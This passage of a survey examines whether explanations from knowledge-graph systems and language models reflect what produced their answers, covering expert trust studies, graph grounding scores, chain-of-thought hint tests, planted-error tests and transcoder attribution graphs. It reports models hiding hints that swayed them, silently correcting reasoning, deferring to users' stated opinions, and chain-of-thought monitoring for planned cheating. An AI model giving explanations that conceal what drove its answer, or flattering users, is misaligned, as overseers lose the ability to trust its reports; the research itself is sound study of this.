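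Expert ratings suggest that adding a graph can make an explanation worse. For *AdaPath* (2026), nine biomedical experts rated the reasoning of three systems on ten questions for biological validity and relevance, without knowing which system was which. AdaPath, which retrieves paths suited to each question, scored highest on both. Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores a knowledge graph, scored below a language model that wrote out its reasoning without a graph. The paper suggests that retrieved paths may do harm when they stray from the biological mechanism in the question. The experts saw shortened versions of some very long outputs, so the ratings do not show how readable the full records were.

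### Doctors and drug predictions

A path that experts rate highly may still not help them make decisions. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* with TxGNN, a neural network that predicts new uses for existing drugs. TxGNN was trained on a medical knowledge graph with about eight million links. A second program estimates which links matter most to a prediction and displays them as paths, for example from a disease to a protein to a drug that targets it.

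Twelve medical experts judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, of which 12 were correct and 4 were wrong. The experts were five practising doctors, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Huang and colleagues report that the experts' judgements were 46% more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only the prediction and a confidence score.

That figure is also relative. *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, an earlier paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Each expert judged four predictions in each of four conditions, for a total of 48 judgements per condition. The experts were right in 26 of the 48 (54.2%) without an explanation and 38 (79.2%) with paths. With paths, they also took longer (58 seconds per prediction instead of 18) and felt more confident (3.5 out of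 5 instead of 2.4).

One of the other two conditions presented the explanation as a list of important neighbouring nodes, and the other presented it as a network diagram. The experts were not significantly more accurate with either format than with no explanation, and they took over 90 seconds per prediction with each. The same algorithm chose the links in all three displays, so the form of the explanation seems to matter.

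The increase in accuracy does not show that the experts got better at catching TxGNN's mistakes. Since 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, someone who accepted all of them would be right 75% of the time, almost as often as the experts who saw paths. If each condition had the same mix, its 48 judgements would cover 36 correct predictions and 12 wrong ones. The totals in this table match the experiment, but the other numbers are invented:

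| Condition | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 of 36 | 6 of 12 | 26 |
| Paths, if they improve judgement | 28 of 36 | 10 of 12 | 38 |
| Paths, if they mainly increase trust | 34 of 36 | 4 of 12 | 38 |

In the last row, accuracy rises even though the experts accept more wrong predictions. Telling the two possibilities apart requires separate results for correct and wrong predictions. This experiment was also small, and the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Huang and colleagues call it a pilot and recommend a larger study.

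The interviews are more reassuring about trust. Wang and colleagues saw no blind faith in the explanations, and all 12 participants said they used their own knowledge first. Several regarded a path from a disease through a protein to a drug as strong evidence. One participant described a longer path, which linked two proteins through a part of the body where both occur or both are absent, as "more like a correlation rather than a causation". This is the same complaint as with Chuck Connors's path, and here an expert could use it to discount a prediction.

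During the tutorial, the participant who made that comment thought the network diagrams were much better than the other displays, but preferred paths after using both to make decisions. Preference surveys can therefore be misleading. In *KGExplainer* (2024), respondents chose small network diagrams from the system of that name as the best explanation in 65 of 78 judgements, ahead of two path-based methods, but they did not have to decide whether any prediction was true.

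### When the answer or the path is wrong

Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, deliberately included questions that their system, LinkQ, tends to get wrong. LinkQ uses a language model to turn a question into a graph query, then draws the route the query will take through the graph. In a test on 120 questions, its accuracy ranged from 54% to 92% depending on the type of question, well above GPT-4's accuracy when writing queries without LinkQ's step-by-step procedure.

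Fourteen practitioners used LinkQ while thinking aloud. The researchers told them LinkQ would make mistakes and showed them one, and the interface contained warnings. Even so, participants often trusted wrong answers. Those who knew knowledge graphs well studied the drawn path and tended to believe the result if the path matched what they expected. Before running the query, one was certain the answer would be correct. Some made up reasons why an incorrect answer might be right.

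A path can look right but lead to the wrong answer, for example if the program picked the wrong entity. Seven of the 14 participants checked answers by opening the linked sources, and five cross-checked related facts in the graph. Four accepted answers without checking. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how much the drawings themselves increased trust.

In *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of false paths in explanations of film recommendations. They showed 164 people explanations such as "because it shares an actor with a film you enjoyed", some accurate and others containing links that were false or made no sense. The false explanations came from an earlier model, and only 6% of its three-link film paths consisted entirely of links in the knowledge graph.

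Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 3. Among those not warned about errors, the false paths scored higher than a plain "because you watched this film" for transparency (2.00 against 1.66) but lower for trust (1.51 against 1.67). Accurate paths scored highest on both, but the researchers had written those by hand, so better wording may explain part of the difference.

Only 23.3% of participants spotted the errors. Among those told to be careful, 13.3% found them, compared with 33.3% of those given no warning. The warned group also raised more false alarms about accurate paths (22.0% compared with 10.7%). The warning seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better at finding mistakes. A program could have caught any link missing from the graph by looking it up.

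Newer studies of language models' explanations, which are usually text and not graph paths, find similar problems. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people judged answers that a language model based on retrieved documents. Their trust did not always match the answers' quality, and some ignored the explanations when they felt they already understood the topic.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) separates accuracy from false trust, the acceptance of a wrong answer as correct. People who could not solve a problem themselves judged the model's solution more accurately when they also saw its reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or arguments for and against the solution. Seeing arguments on both sides also reduced their false trust. But even people who said they knew the answer immediately still had a false-trust rate of 28.6% when they saw both sides.

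## Whether a stated path or chain of thought produces the answer

Researchers can test whether a path produced an answer by keeping the question fixed, changing the evidence or the reasoning, and checking whether the answer changes too. People's ratings can't show this. The test works both for a path that a program gives to a language model and for a chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer.

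A language model that receives the question about Paris's currency along with the path from Paris to France to the Euro might answer "Euro" without using the path. It could rely instead on parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights without an outside source. One test is to replace the Euro in the path with the French franc. A model that relies on the path should then answer "French franc", while one that relies on parametric knowledge should still answer "Euro". Deleting the path is less informative, because an unchanged answer could mean either that the model never used the path or that it used the path the first time and parametric knowledge the second.

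Even then, the test shows only that the evidence affected the answer. The model might have answered "French franc" because it was the only currency in the prompt, without following the link from Paris to France.

### How language models use a graph

In a system called Reasoning on Graphs, a language model proposes sequences of relations that might lead to the answer, such as capital_of and then currency. A program finds the matching paths in the graph and puts them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer. *PathHD: Encoder-Free Knowledge-Graph Reasoning with LLMs via Hyperdimensional Path Retrieval* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses the language model only once. PathHD picks the paths by comparing vectors and gives them to the model as a numbered list. The model has to return an answer, the numbers of the paths that support it and a short reason. The numbers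 help a reader find the relevant triples, but the model generates them just as it generates the answer, so they don't prove that it relied on those paths.

Think-on-Graph starts at the entities named in the question and follows links through the graph. At each step, the language model chooses a few entities to continue from. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows how this can miss the answer. Its example question is which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners. If the model keeps three of them, it can't reach any director who worked only with the other 94. It may also skip Adrien Brody, whose entry has a code instead of a readable name. Plan-on-Graph explores similarly, but it plans a route in advance and can correct it.

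Liu and colleagues' own system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR), has the language model choose the relations and the database find the entities. For the Oscar question, the model picks "award winner" followed by "worked with". The program turns this chain into a query that follows all 97 winners at once, as a path query does. A second chain looks up the directors' nationalities and keeps the Americans. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph rely on the language model's memory for this last check, so they might wrongly keep Tom Hooper, who is British.

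A language model that writes the final answer may not have used the path in its prompt, even if that path is correct. If a query returns the answer instead, the triples it matched did produce the answer, and deleting them would remove it unless another path led to the same answer. But the language model still chose the relations in the query, and the query doesn't record why.

### Five versions of the same graph

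Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, test what a language model does when the graph changes and the question doesn't. They took questions that came with ready-made database queries, ran the queries on Wikidata, and extracted the path to each answer together with the surrounding facts. They then made four altered versions of each graph. The paper illustrates them with the question about Paris:

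| Graph | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | Euro |
| Cut | A link that the path needs is missing | Insufficient information |
| Similar entities | Extra entities of the same type as the answer, such as the French franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Hubs | Extra entities with many links, such as Europe | Euro |
| Swapped | The French franc takes the Euro's place | French franc |

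Of 6,046 candidate questions, 4,028 passed all the checks. Each is paired with five graphs, which gives 20,140 question-graph pairs. A question keeps the same four options in the same order across its five graphs: the true answer, the swapped answer, "insufficient information" and one more wrong answer. Random guessing would therefore score 25%.

A baseline that always retrieves facts from the graph and passes them to a language model scored 60.9% on intact graphs. Similar entities and hubs made little difference, with scores of 59.3% and 59.9%. On swapped graphs the score fell to 42.4%. A swapped graph has the same shape as an intact one, so its path should be no harder to follow. The score most likely fell because the path conflicts with what the model learned in training. The score alone doesn't show whether the model chose the true answer in these cases or one of the other two options.

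Some systems save time by retrieving facts only when a question looks hard to answer from memory. Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to decide this from the question alone. With one version of the classifier, the system used the graph for only 31.6% of questions, and accuracy on swapped graphs fell to 32.7%. No such classifier can tell the five versions of the graph apart, because its only input is the question.

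On cut graphs, the baseline correctly chose "insufficient information" 54.6% of the time. A more cautious retrieval system reached 69.9%, but scored only 31.3% on intact graphs. A high score on cut graphs means little by itself, because a program that always chose "insufficient information" would score 100% on cut graphs and 0% on the other four.

### Why relevant facts made the answers worse

Pham and colleagues then tried to help the language model by pointing out which facts mattered. A small neural network rated how relevant each fact was to the question, and the program added these ratings to the prompt. The facts and the language model stayed the same. These are the percentages of correct responses on three of the five graphs:

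| Graph | Facts only | With relevance ratings | With ratings and a sufficiency gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76 | 69.02 | 69.02 |
| Cut | 55.41 | 47.39 | 67.85 |
| Similar entities | 62.14 | 66.63 | 60.10 |

The ratings helped whenever the graph still supported an answer. The largest gain, 7.55 points, was on swapped graphs, which suggests that the ratings made the model follow the graph more often. The ratings did harm on cut graphs because they measured only whether a fact was relevant, not whether the graph had enough facts to answer the question. If the link from France to its currency is missing, "Paris is the capital of France" is still highly relevant. Drawing attention to it encourages the model to answer, and the model can supply the missing currency from memory.

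For the sufficiency gate, the small network also estimates how likely the graph as a whole is to support an answer. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program responds "insufficient information" whatever the language model would have answered. Pham and colleagues trained the network on pairs of intact and cut graphs and set the threshold using 300 other questions. With the gate, accuracy on cut graphs rose from 55.41% to 67.85%, and average accuracy across all five graphs rose from 57.17% to 62.78%.

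The language model did not get better at noticing gaps in the evidence, because a separate program, the gate, made that decision. The gate was also sometimes too cautious, which is why accuracy on graphs with similar entities fell below the score for facts only. It may partly have learned to look for the words "Unknown entity", which appeared in about 99% of the cut graphs but usually don't mark missing facts in real graphs.

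Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Trust* that models given facts retrieved from a graph often report high confidence even when those facts are incomplete or unreliable.

### A score for where an answer came from

Liu and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem. Their Knowledge-Grounded Rate is based on which part of a system produced each answer:

- 1 if a query on the graph returned the answer
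- 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the language model chose among them using its own knowledge
- 0 if the language model answered from memory

The rate is the average over all questions. For example, if a system answers 50 questions entirely from the graph, 30 partly from it and 20 from memory, its rate is (50 + 15 + 0) / 100, or 65%.

The score for memory is needed because these systems can fall back on memory when their graph search fails. One test question was which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Think-on-Graph called the language model 32 times without reaching the right part of the graph, then answered "University of Washington" from memory. Plan-on-Graph did the same after 30 calls. CCoR retrieved Robinson's eight teams, looked up the fight song and returned the expected answer, "Washington Huskies football", after six calls.

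Liu and colleagues ran all three systems with GPT-4.1-mini on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions, most of which need several links or an extra condition such as the fight song. F1 measures how well a system's answers match the full set of correct ones.

| System | Grounding score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 30.3 | 41.2 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| CCoR | 69.1 | 57.8 |

The same language model with no graph had an F1 of 35.2 when it wrote out its reasoning, so much of what the first two systems got right may have come from memory. CCoR's second chain accounts for a large part of its lead. When Liu and colleagues removed that chain and let the language model check conditions such as nationality, the grounding score fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0.

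The score classifies how a system produced an answer, but doesn't test what caused it by changing a fact in the graph and checking whether the answer changes. This omission matters most for answers that score 0.5, because the language model might have picked the same candidate without the graph. The value of 0.5 is also a convention. A system that gets partial help from the graph on every question has the same score as one that answers half its questions from the graph and half from memory.

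Liu and colleagues also multiply the grounding score by F1 to measure faithfulness and accuracy together, and CCoR scores 39.9. This product can be misleading because both numbers are averages over all the questions. Suppose a system answers half the questions from the graph, all incorrectly, and the other half from memory, all correctly. Its combined score would be 50% × 50% = 25%, although no answer was both correct and based on the graph.

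### Hints that change the answer

A chain of thought has no underlying graph that researchers can change, so they change something else, such as the prompt. In one method, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

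Researchers at Anthropic used this method in 2025 with six types of hint, including suggested answers and visual patterns. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations were longer on average than faithful ones. Anthropic's researchers also tried reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewarded the model for correct answers. It made the explanations a little more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

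Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint had influenced a model's answer, the rate at which the model mentioned it ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training were better predictors of this rate than its size. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or invited them to agree with someone (53.9%).

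DeepSeek-R1 also did better in an earlier test, reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), where it described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model is in general.

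In Young's study, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers leave out most of the reasoning, including the hint.

Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgement. A model might write that "the professor suggests C" and then argue for C on other grounds. In a separate analysis, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, two of the methods gave the same verdict hardly more often than they would have by chance.

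The test can reveal an omission, but it can't show that a chain of thought is complete, because one that includes the hint may still omit something else that influenced the answer.

### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert a flawed argument at the start of a model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. The question stays the same. Their 7,186 test items cover seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, law and reviewing scientific papers. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed arguments, GPT-5 screened them and people checked a sample.

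Suppose a model normally gets 18 for a mathematics problem, and the planted argument contains a subtle error that leads to 20. Several things can happen:

- The model continues to 20 and answers 20. The answer is wrong, but it follows from the reasoning, so this counts as faithful.
- The model continues to 20 but answers 18 without explaining why. The answer is right, but the reasoning does not support it.
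- The model switches back to 18 in its reasoning without pointing out the error. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction and count it as unfaithful.

A model must meet two conditions to count as faithful. Its reasoning and answer must agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless the text identifies the reason for a change. The planted argument must also change the reasoning's conclusion or the final answer. Han and colleagues use only cases where the planted argument contradicts the model's usual reasoning, because otherwise there would be no change to detect.

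Under the second condition, a model that points out the planted error and returns to 18 fails the test by the paper's formula, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most people would consider that an ideal response. Such responses probably don't account for most of the failures, though, because the most common problem was inconsistency after the planted argument.

Across 12 models with publicly available weights, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful cases, at 73.3%, and gpt-oss-120b was near the bottom, at 27.5%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The larger of the two Qwen3 models scored far higher than the smaller one, but gpt-oss-120b scored lower than gpt-oss-20b.

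Models were faithful in 24.2% of programming cases and 28.1% of mathematics cases, compared with 70.2% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that after a mistake in mathematics or code, a model must change course to reach a working solution, and models often do this without saying so. In law, a model can continue from a flawed argument and still reach a defensible conclusion. The low scores in mathematics may therefore partly reflect the models' ability to recover from mistakes.

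Reinforcement learning seems to make models' reasoning less faithful when it follows training on worked examples. MiMo-7B's reasoning was faithful in 60.1% of cases after training on examples and in 46.3% after reinforcement learning. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. Han and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning mainly rewarding correct answers in the right format. A model gets the same reward whether or not its answer follows from its reasoning.

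Han and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and faithfulness after accounting for differences between models and tasks (0.09, not statistically significant). The model with the most correct answers therefore may not give the most faithful explanations.

The main experiment left out models available only through companies' services, because those services usually don't let users edit a model's reasoning directly. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written, so the test no longer measured how they handled their own reasoning.

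### Training for faithfulness

Training may also be able to make explanations more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model's chain of thought if it helps a second model predict what the first would have answered in a slightly different situation.

For example, a prompt might include the user's opinion that the answer is no. The second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first model would have answered without that opinion. The prediction will be wrong if the chain of thought omits the opinion's effect on the answer or claims an effect it didn't have, so training discourages both. When a chain of thought leads to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrites it to describe the opinion's influence, and the successful rewrites become training examples.

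In one test question, a user asks whether it was wrong for someone to eat the last donut when their husband was saving it for the morning. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no and gave the reason that eating the donut was only a minor offence. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that eating the donut would usually count as unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. The training made the model more open about deferring to the user but did not make it defer less.

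On one set of logic questions, the second model's rate of detecting such influences rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts measure performance as the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced cases correctly identified. With 3% false alarms, a detection rate of 12% scores √(0.12 × 0.97), or about 34%, and a rate of 87% scores about 92%. Their main result is a gain of 35 points on this measure, for a different set of questions. Simply asking a model to be faithful worked less well, even when the prompt described the test.

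The improvement was limited. When Hase and Potts used more general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals or reversing "most" and "least", the second model's predictions improved by only about 2 points. The gains from training on hints also didn't carry over to these changes. The combined score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect.

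This training rewards explanations that predict a model's behaviour. A model could learn which kinds of hint usually sway it and describe them correctly without using the description to reach its answer. The description would still help someone judge when to distrust the model, but it would summarise how the model usually behaves rather than record the steps behind a particular answer.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

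Models don't always need a chain of thought to reach their answers. One way to test this is to cut the text short and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, and also inserted mistakes into the text. According to Young's summary, how much the answer depended on the text varied considerably from task to task. If a model gives the same answer without the text, it did not need to write the text, though the text may still describe a sound way of reaching the answer.

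If a step is missing from the stated chain of thought, the model may still have carried it out in its activations.

### Turning reasoning text into a graph

A chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of words, with repetitions, false starts and corrections. Some researchers convert it into a graph of claims and dependencies, which looks much more like a path-based record.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this for logic puzzles such as Sudoku:

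1. A program divides the text into sentences.
2. Fixed patterns and a language model extract individual claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9".
3. A language model checks that each claim really appears in the text.
4. For each claim, a language model looks for a rule that derives it from earlier claims and draws a link from each premise. If a premise is missing, it adds a placeholder. If it finds no rule, it marks the claim as simply stated.
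5. A puzzle program checks whether each claim is correct.

The last step is reliable because the puzzles have exact rules and a known solution. Step 4 is less reliable. Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 of the derivations and found 75.5% fully correct, counting a derivation as wrong if even one premise was missing. If errors were independent, a chain of five derivations would be entirely correct only about 25% of the time. The graph can still be useful for statistics on many texts, but relying on any one chain without checking it is risky.

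*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs for science and other academic questions, which have no puzzle program to check the steps. A parser splits the text at words such as "therefore" and "however". A small language model then classifies every pair of steps (780 pairs in a 40-step text) by whether the later step follows from the earlier one, repeats it, comments on it or is unrelated to it. Finally, the program merges steps that repeat each other.

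Banfi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the shape of these graphs, without the words, whether the final answer was correct. For one model's texts, it was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for a simpler method based on length. Early planning steps carried more weight in the prediction when the answer was correct, while steps that combined many earlier lines of reasoning carried more weight when it was wrong.

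The graph's shape was almost no help in telling whether an individual step was true. A similar network identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps that another language model had labeled as mistaken or unsupported. This makes sense because a false calculation can occupy the same place in a graph as a correct one. Banfi and colleagues point out that their analysis of important steps explains the network that processes the graphs, not the language model that generated the text.

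Converting the text into a graph therefore doesn't make it faithful. Suppose a hint leads a model to choose option C, and the model then writes a five-step argument for C that never mentions the hint. The conversion would produce five linked claims ending at C. Every link might be a reasonable inference, but the graph would omit the hint because the text did. The links record which statements appear to support which others, as judged by a program that processed the text afterwards. Testing whether a link describes the model's reasoning would require changing the earlier claim and checking whether the later one changed.

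When a system uses a graph to reach its answer, as CCoR does, changing a link that the query follows can change the answer. Editing a graph extracted from a model's chain of thought doesn't change the model's answer, because the model never used that graph.

### Checking an unfaithful text as an argument

It may not always matter whether a chain of thought is faithful. A reader can still check the argument in an unfaithful one, just as a proof checker can verify a proof without knowing how someone found it. If a model chose its answer because of a hint and then wrote a valid argument for it from true premises, the answer is still correct.

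Berdoz and colleagues' program checks each claim against the puzzle without using any information about what happened inside the model. Some systems have the language model translate a question into a computer program, which then calculates the answer. This generated program is a faithful record of the calculation because running it produces the answer, although the language model may have translated the question wrongly.

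This works only if someone can check the argument. In mathematics, an argument for a false conclusion must contain an error or a false premise, and a careful reader can look for it. Many decisions are harder to check. A good reviewer could write a reasonable case for either accepting or rejecting the same paper. If a model rejected the paper because of the author's university but gave the case for rejection as its explanation, a reader could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

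Checking the argument also doesn't show what influenced the decision. If a bank refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but states another reason, a regulator who wants to know whether the bank treats people fairly needs the real reason, even if the stated one is sound.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still contain useful warnings. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that it doesn't have to match a model's internal computation exactly to help people notice bad behaviour, as long as what the model writes is correlated with what it does. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, that is a reason to investigate. But the absence of such a statement is weaker evidence that the model won't cheat, since the hint experiments found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

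## Searching for routes inside neural networks

A language model can complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing "Texas". If it worked out the state first, it did so in its activations, not in the text. To find that step, researchers have to identify which activations represent Texas, then test whether the answer depends on them.

### Superposition

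The simplest possibility is that one neuron, a single unit of the network, represents Texas. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of activations, and lets the directions overlap. This invented example fits three concepts into two neurons:

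- dog = (1, 0)
- bridge = (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text mentions only a dog, the activations are (1, 0). To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the products. This gives 1 for dog and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. If the network treats negative results as 0, it detects only the dog.

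A text about a dog on a bridge gives activations of (0.5, 0.87). The results are about 0.5 for dog, 0.5 for bridge and −1 for rain, so the network still detects the right two concepts. If all three concepts come up together, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once. Superposition also makes single neurons hard to interpret, because if the first neuron has an activation of −0.5, the text could be about a bridge or about rain.

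### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

To undo superposition, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries. In the example above, a dictionary with three entries could describe most texts with one or two of them. The entries are the features, and researchers name each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

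A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network turns them into the activations at the next point. A transcoder models this step by learning to predict the output of one part of the network from its input, using only a few features at a time.

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer usually has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, then processes each token's information separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

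If x is the list of numbers entering the transcoder at a layer, the activations of that layer's features are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU changes every number below a threshold to 0. The predicted MLP output at a layer is the sum of what all the features up to that layer contribute:

ŷ = Σ W_dec a

W_dec is another table of learned weights, with separate values for each pair of layers. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, plus a penalty that grows as more features become active. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features for every token, which would be more accurate but much harder to read.

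The Anthropic team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, the figures are 10 million features, 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%.

### From Dallas to Austin

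*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the transcoder to find out how Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas.

They began by building a copy of the model for this one prompt, with features in place of the MLPs. The copy reuses the attention patterns the original model produced, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other token. It also includes error nodes, correction terms equal to the difference between the MLPs' actual outputs and the features' predictions of them. With these corrections, the copy's output on the prompt is identical to the original's.

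Next, they calculated how much each feature influenced each later one. The influence is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the influences on a feature add up exactly to its total before the threshold. With invented numbers, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" might receive:

- from Texas: 2 × 1.5 = 3
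- from "say a capital": 1 × 2 = 2
- directly from Dallas: 1 × 1 = 1
- from an error node: 0.5

The total is 6.5. Computing it is much like adding up the weight paths in a ReLU network, but with far fewer steps, most of which have names.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others while the model produced one output. Even for a short prompt, it can have millions of links. A program therefore prunes it, removing the nodes and links that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, with 1 as the maximum:

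| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, the researchers manually grouped features with related meanings. In the simplified graph for Dallas, the Dallas features activate Texas features, and the features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to the "say Austin" features.

The graph describes the copy, so the team tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

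The most telling test changed only the middle step. The researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. They also tried places that aren't U.S. states, but changing the answer then took a stronger intervention.

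In Haiku, changing the step changes the answer as expected if the model follows the route. There was no such evidence for the route through France in the vector sum about Paris.

### What the graph leaves out

The copy matches the original only because of its error nodes. Without them, and with attention running normally, the copy using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and the easiest ones, which it answered with at least 80% confidence.

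Error nodes influence other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80, but only 0.61 of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because the gaps left by error nodes accumulate along a route.

Graphs can explain much less when the prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a disguised request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and odd capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

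Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the reasoning, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature that is active after "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this one. When they investigated further, they found three features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer.

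Features that stay inactive are missing too. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them, so it answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented "Michael Batkin". To explain why Haiku answers the question about Jordan, a record has to include the suppressed features, just as a truth maintenance system has to record what it did not find.

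Making a graph easier to read can also make it less faithful to the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features at the first layer, which hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

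Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the copy predicts the effects of interventions. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The predictions became much worse over many layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including Dallas, are the successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model did.

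### Two steps, a shortcut or both

A model that had often seen Dallas and Austin together could name Austin without using Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses such a shortcut alongside the route through Texas. Both favour the same answer, so a correct answer can't show which one the model used. The swap to California shows that Haiku didn't rely only on the shortcut, because it would then still have answered "Austin". However, the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes. Earlier studies found that models use two-step reasoning more in some contexts than in others.

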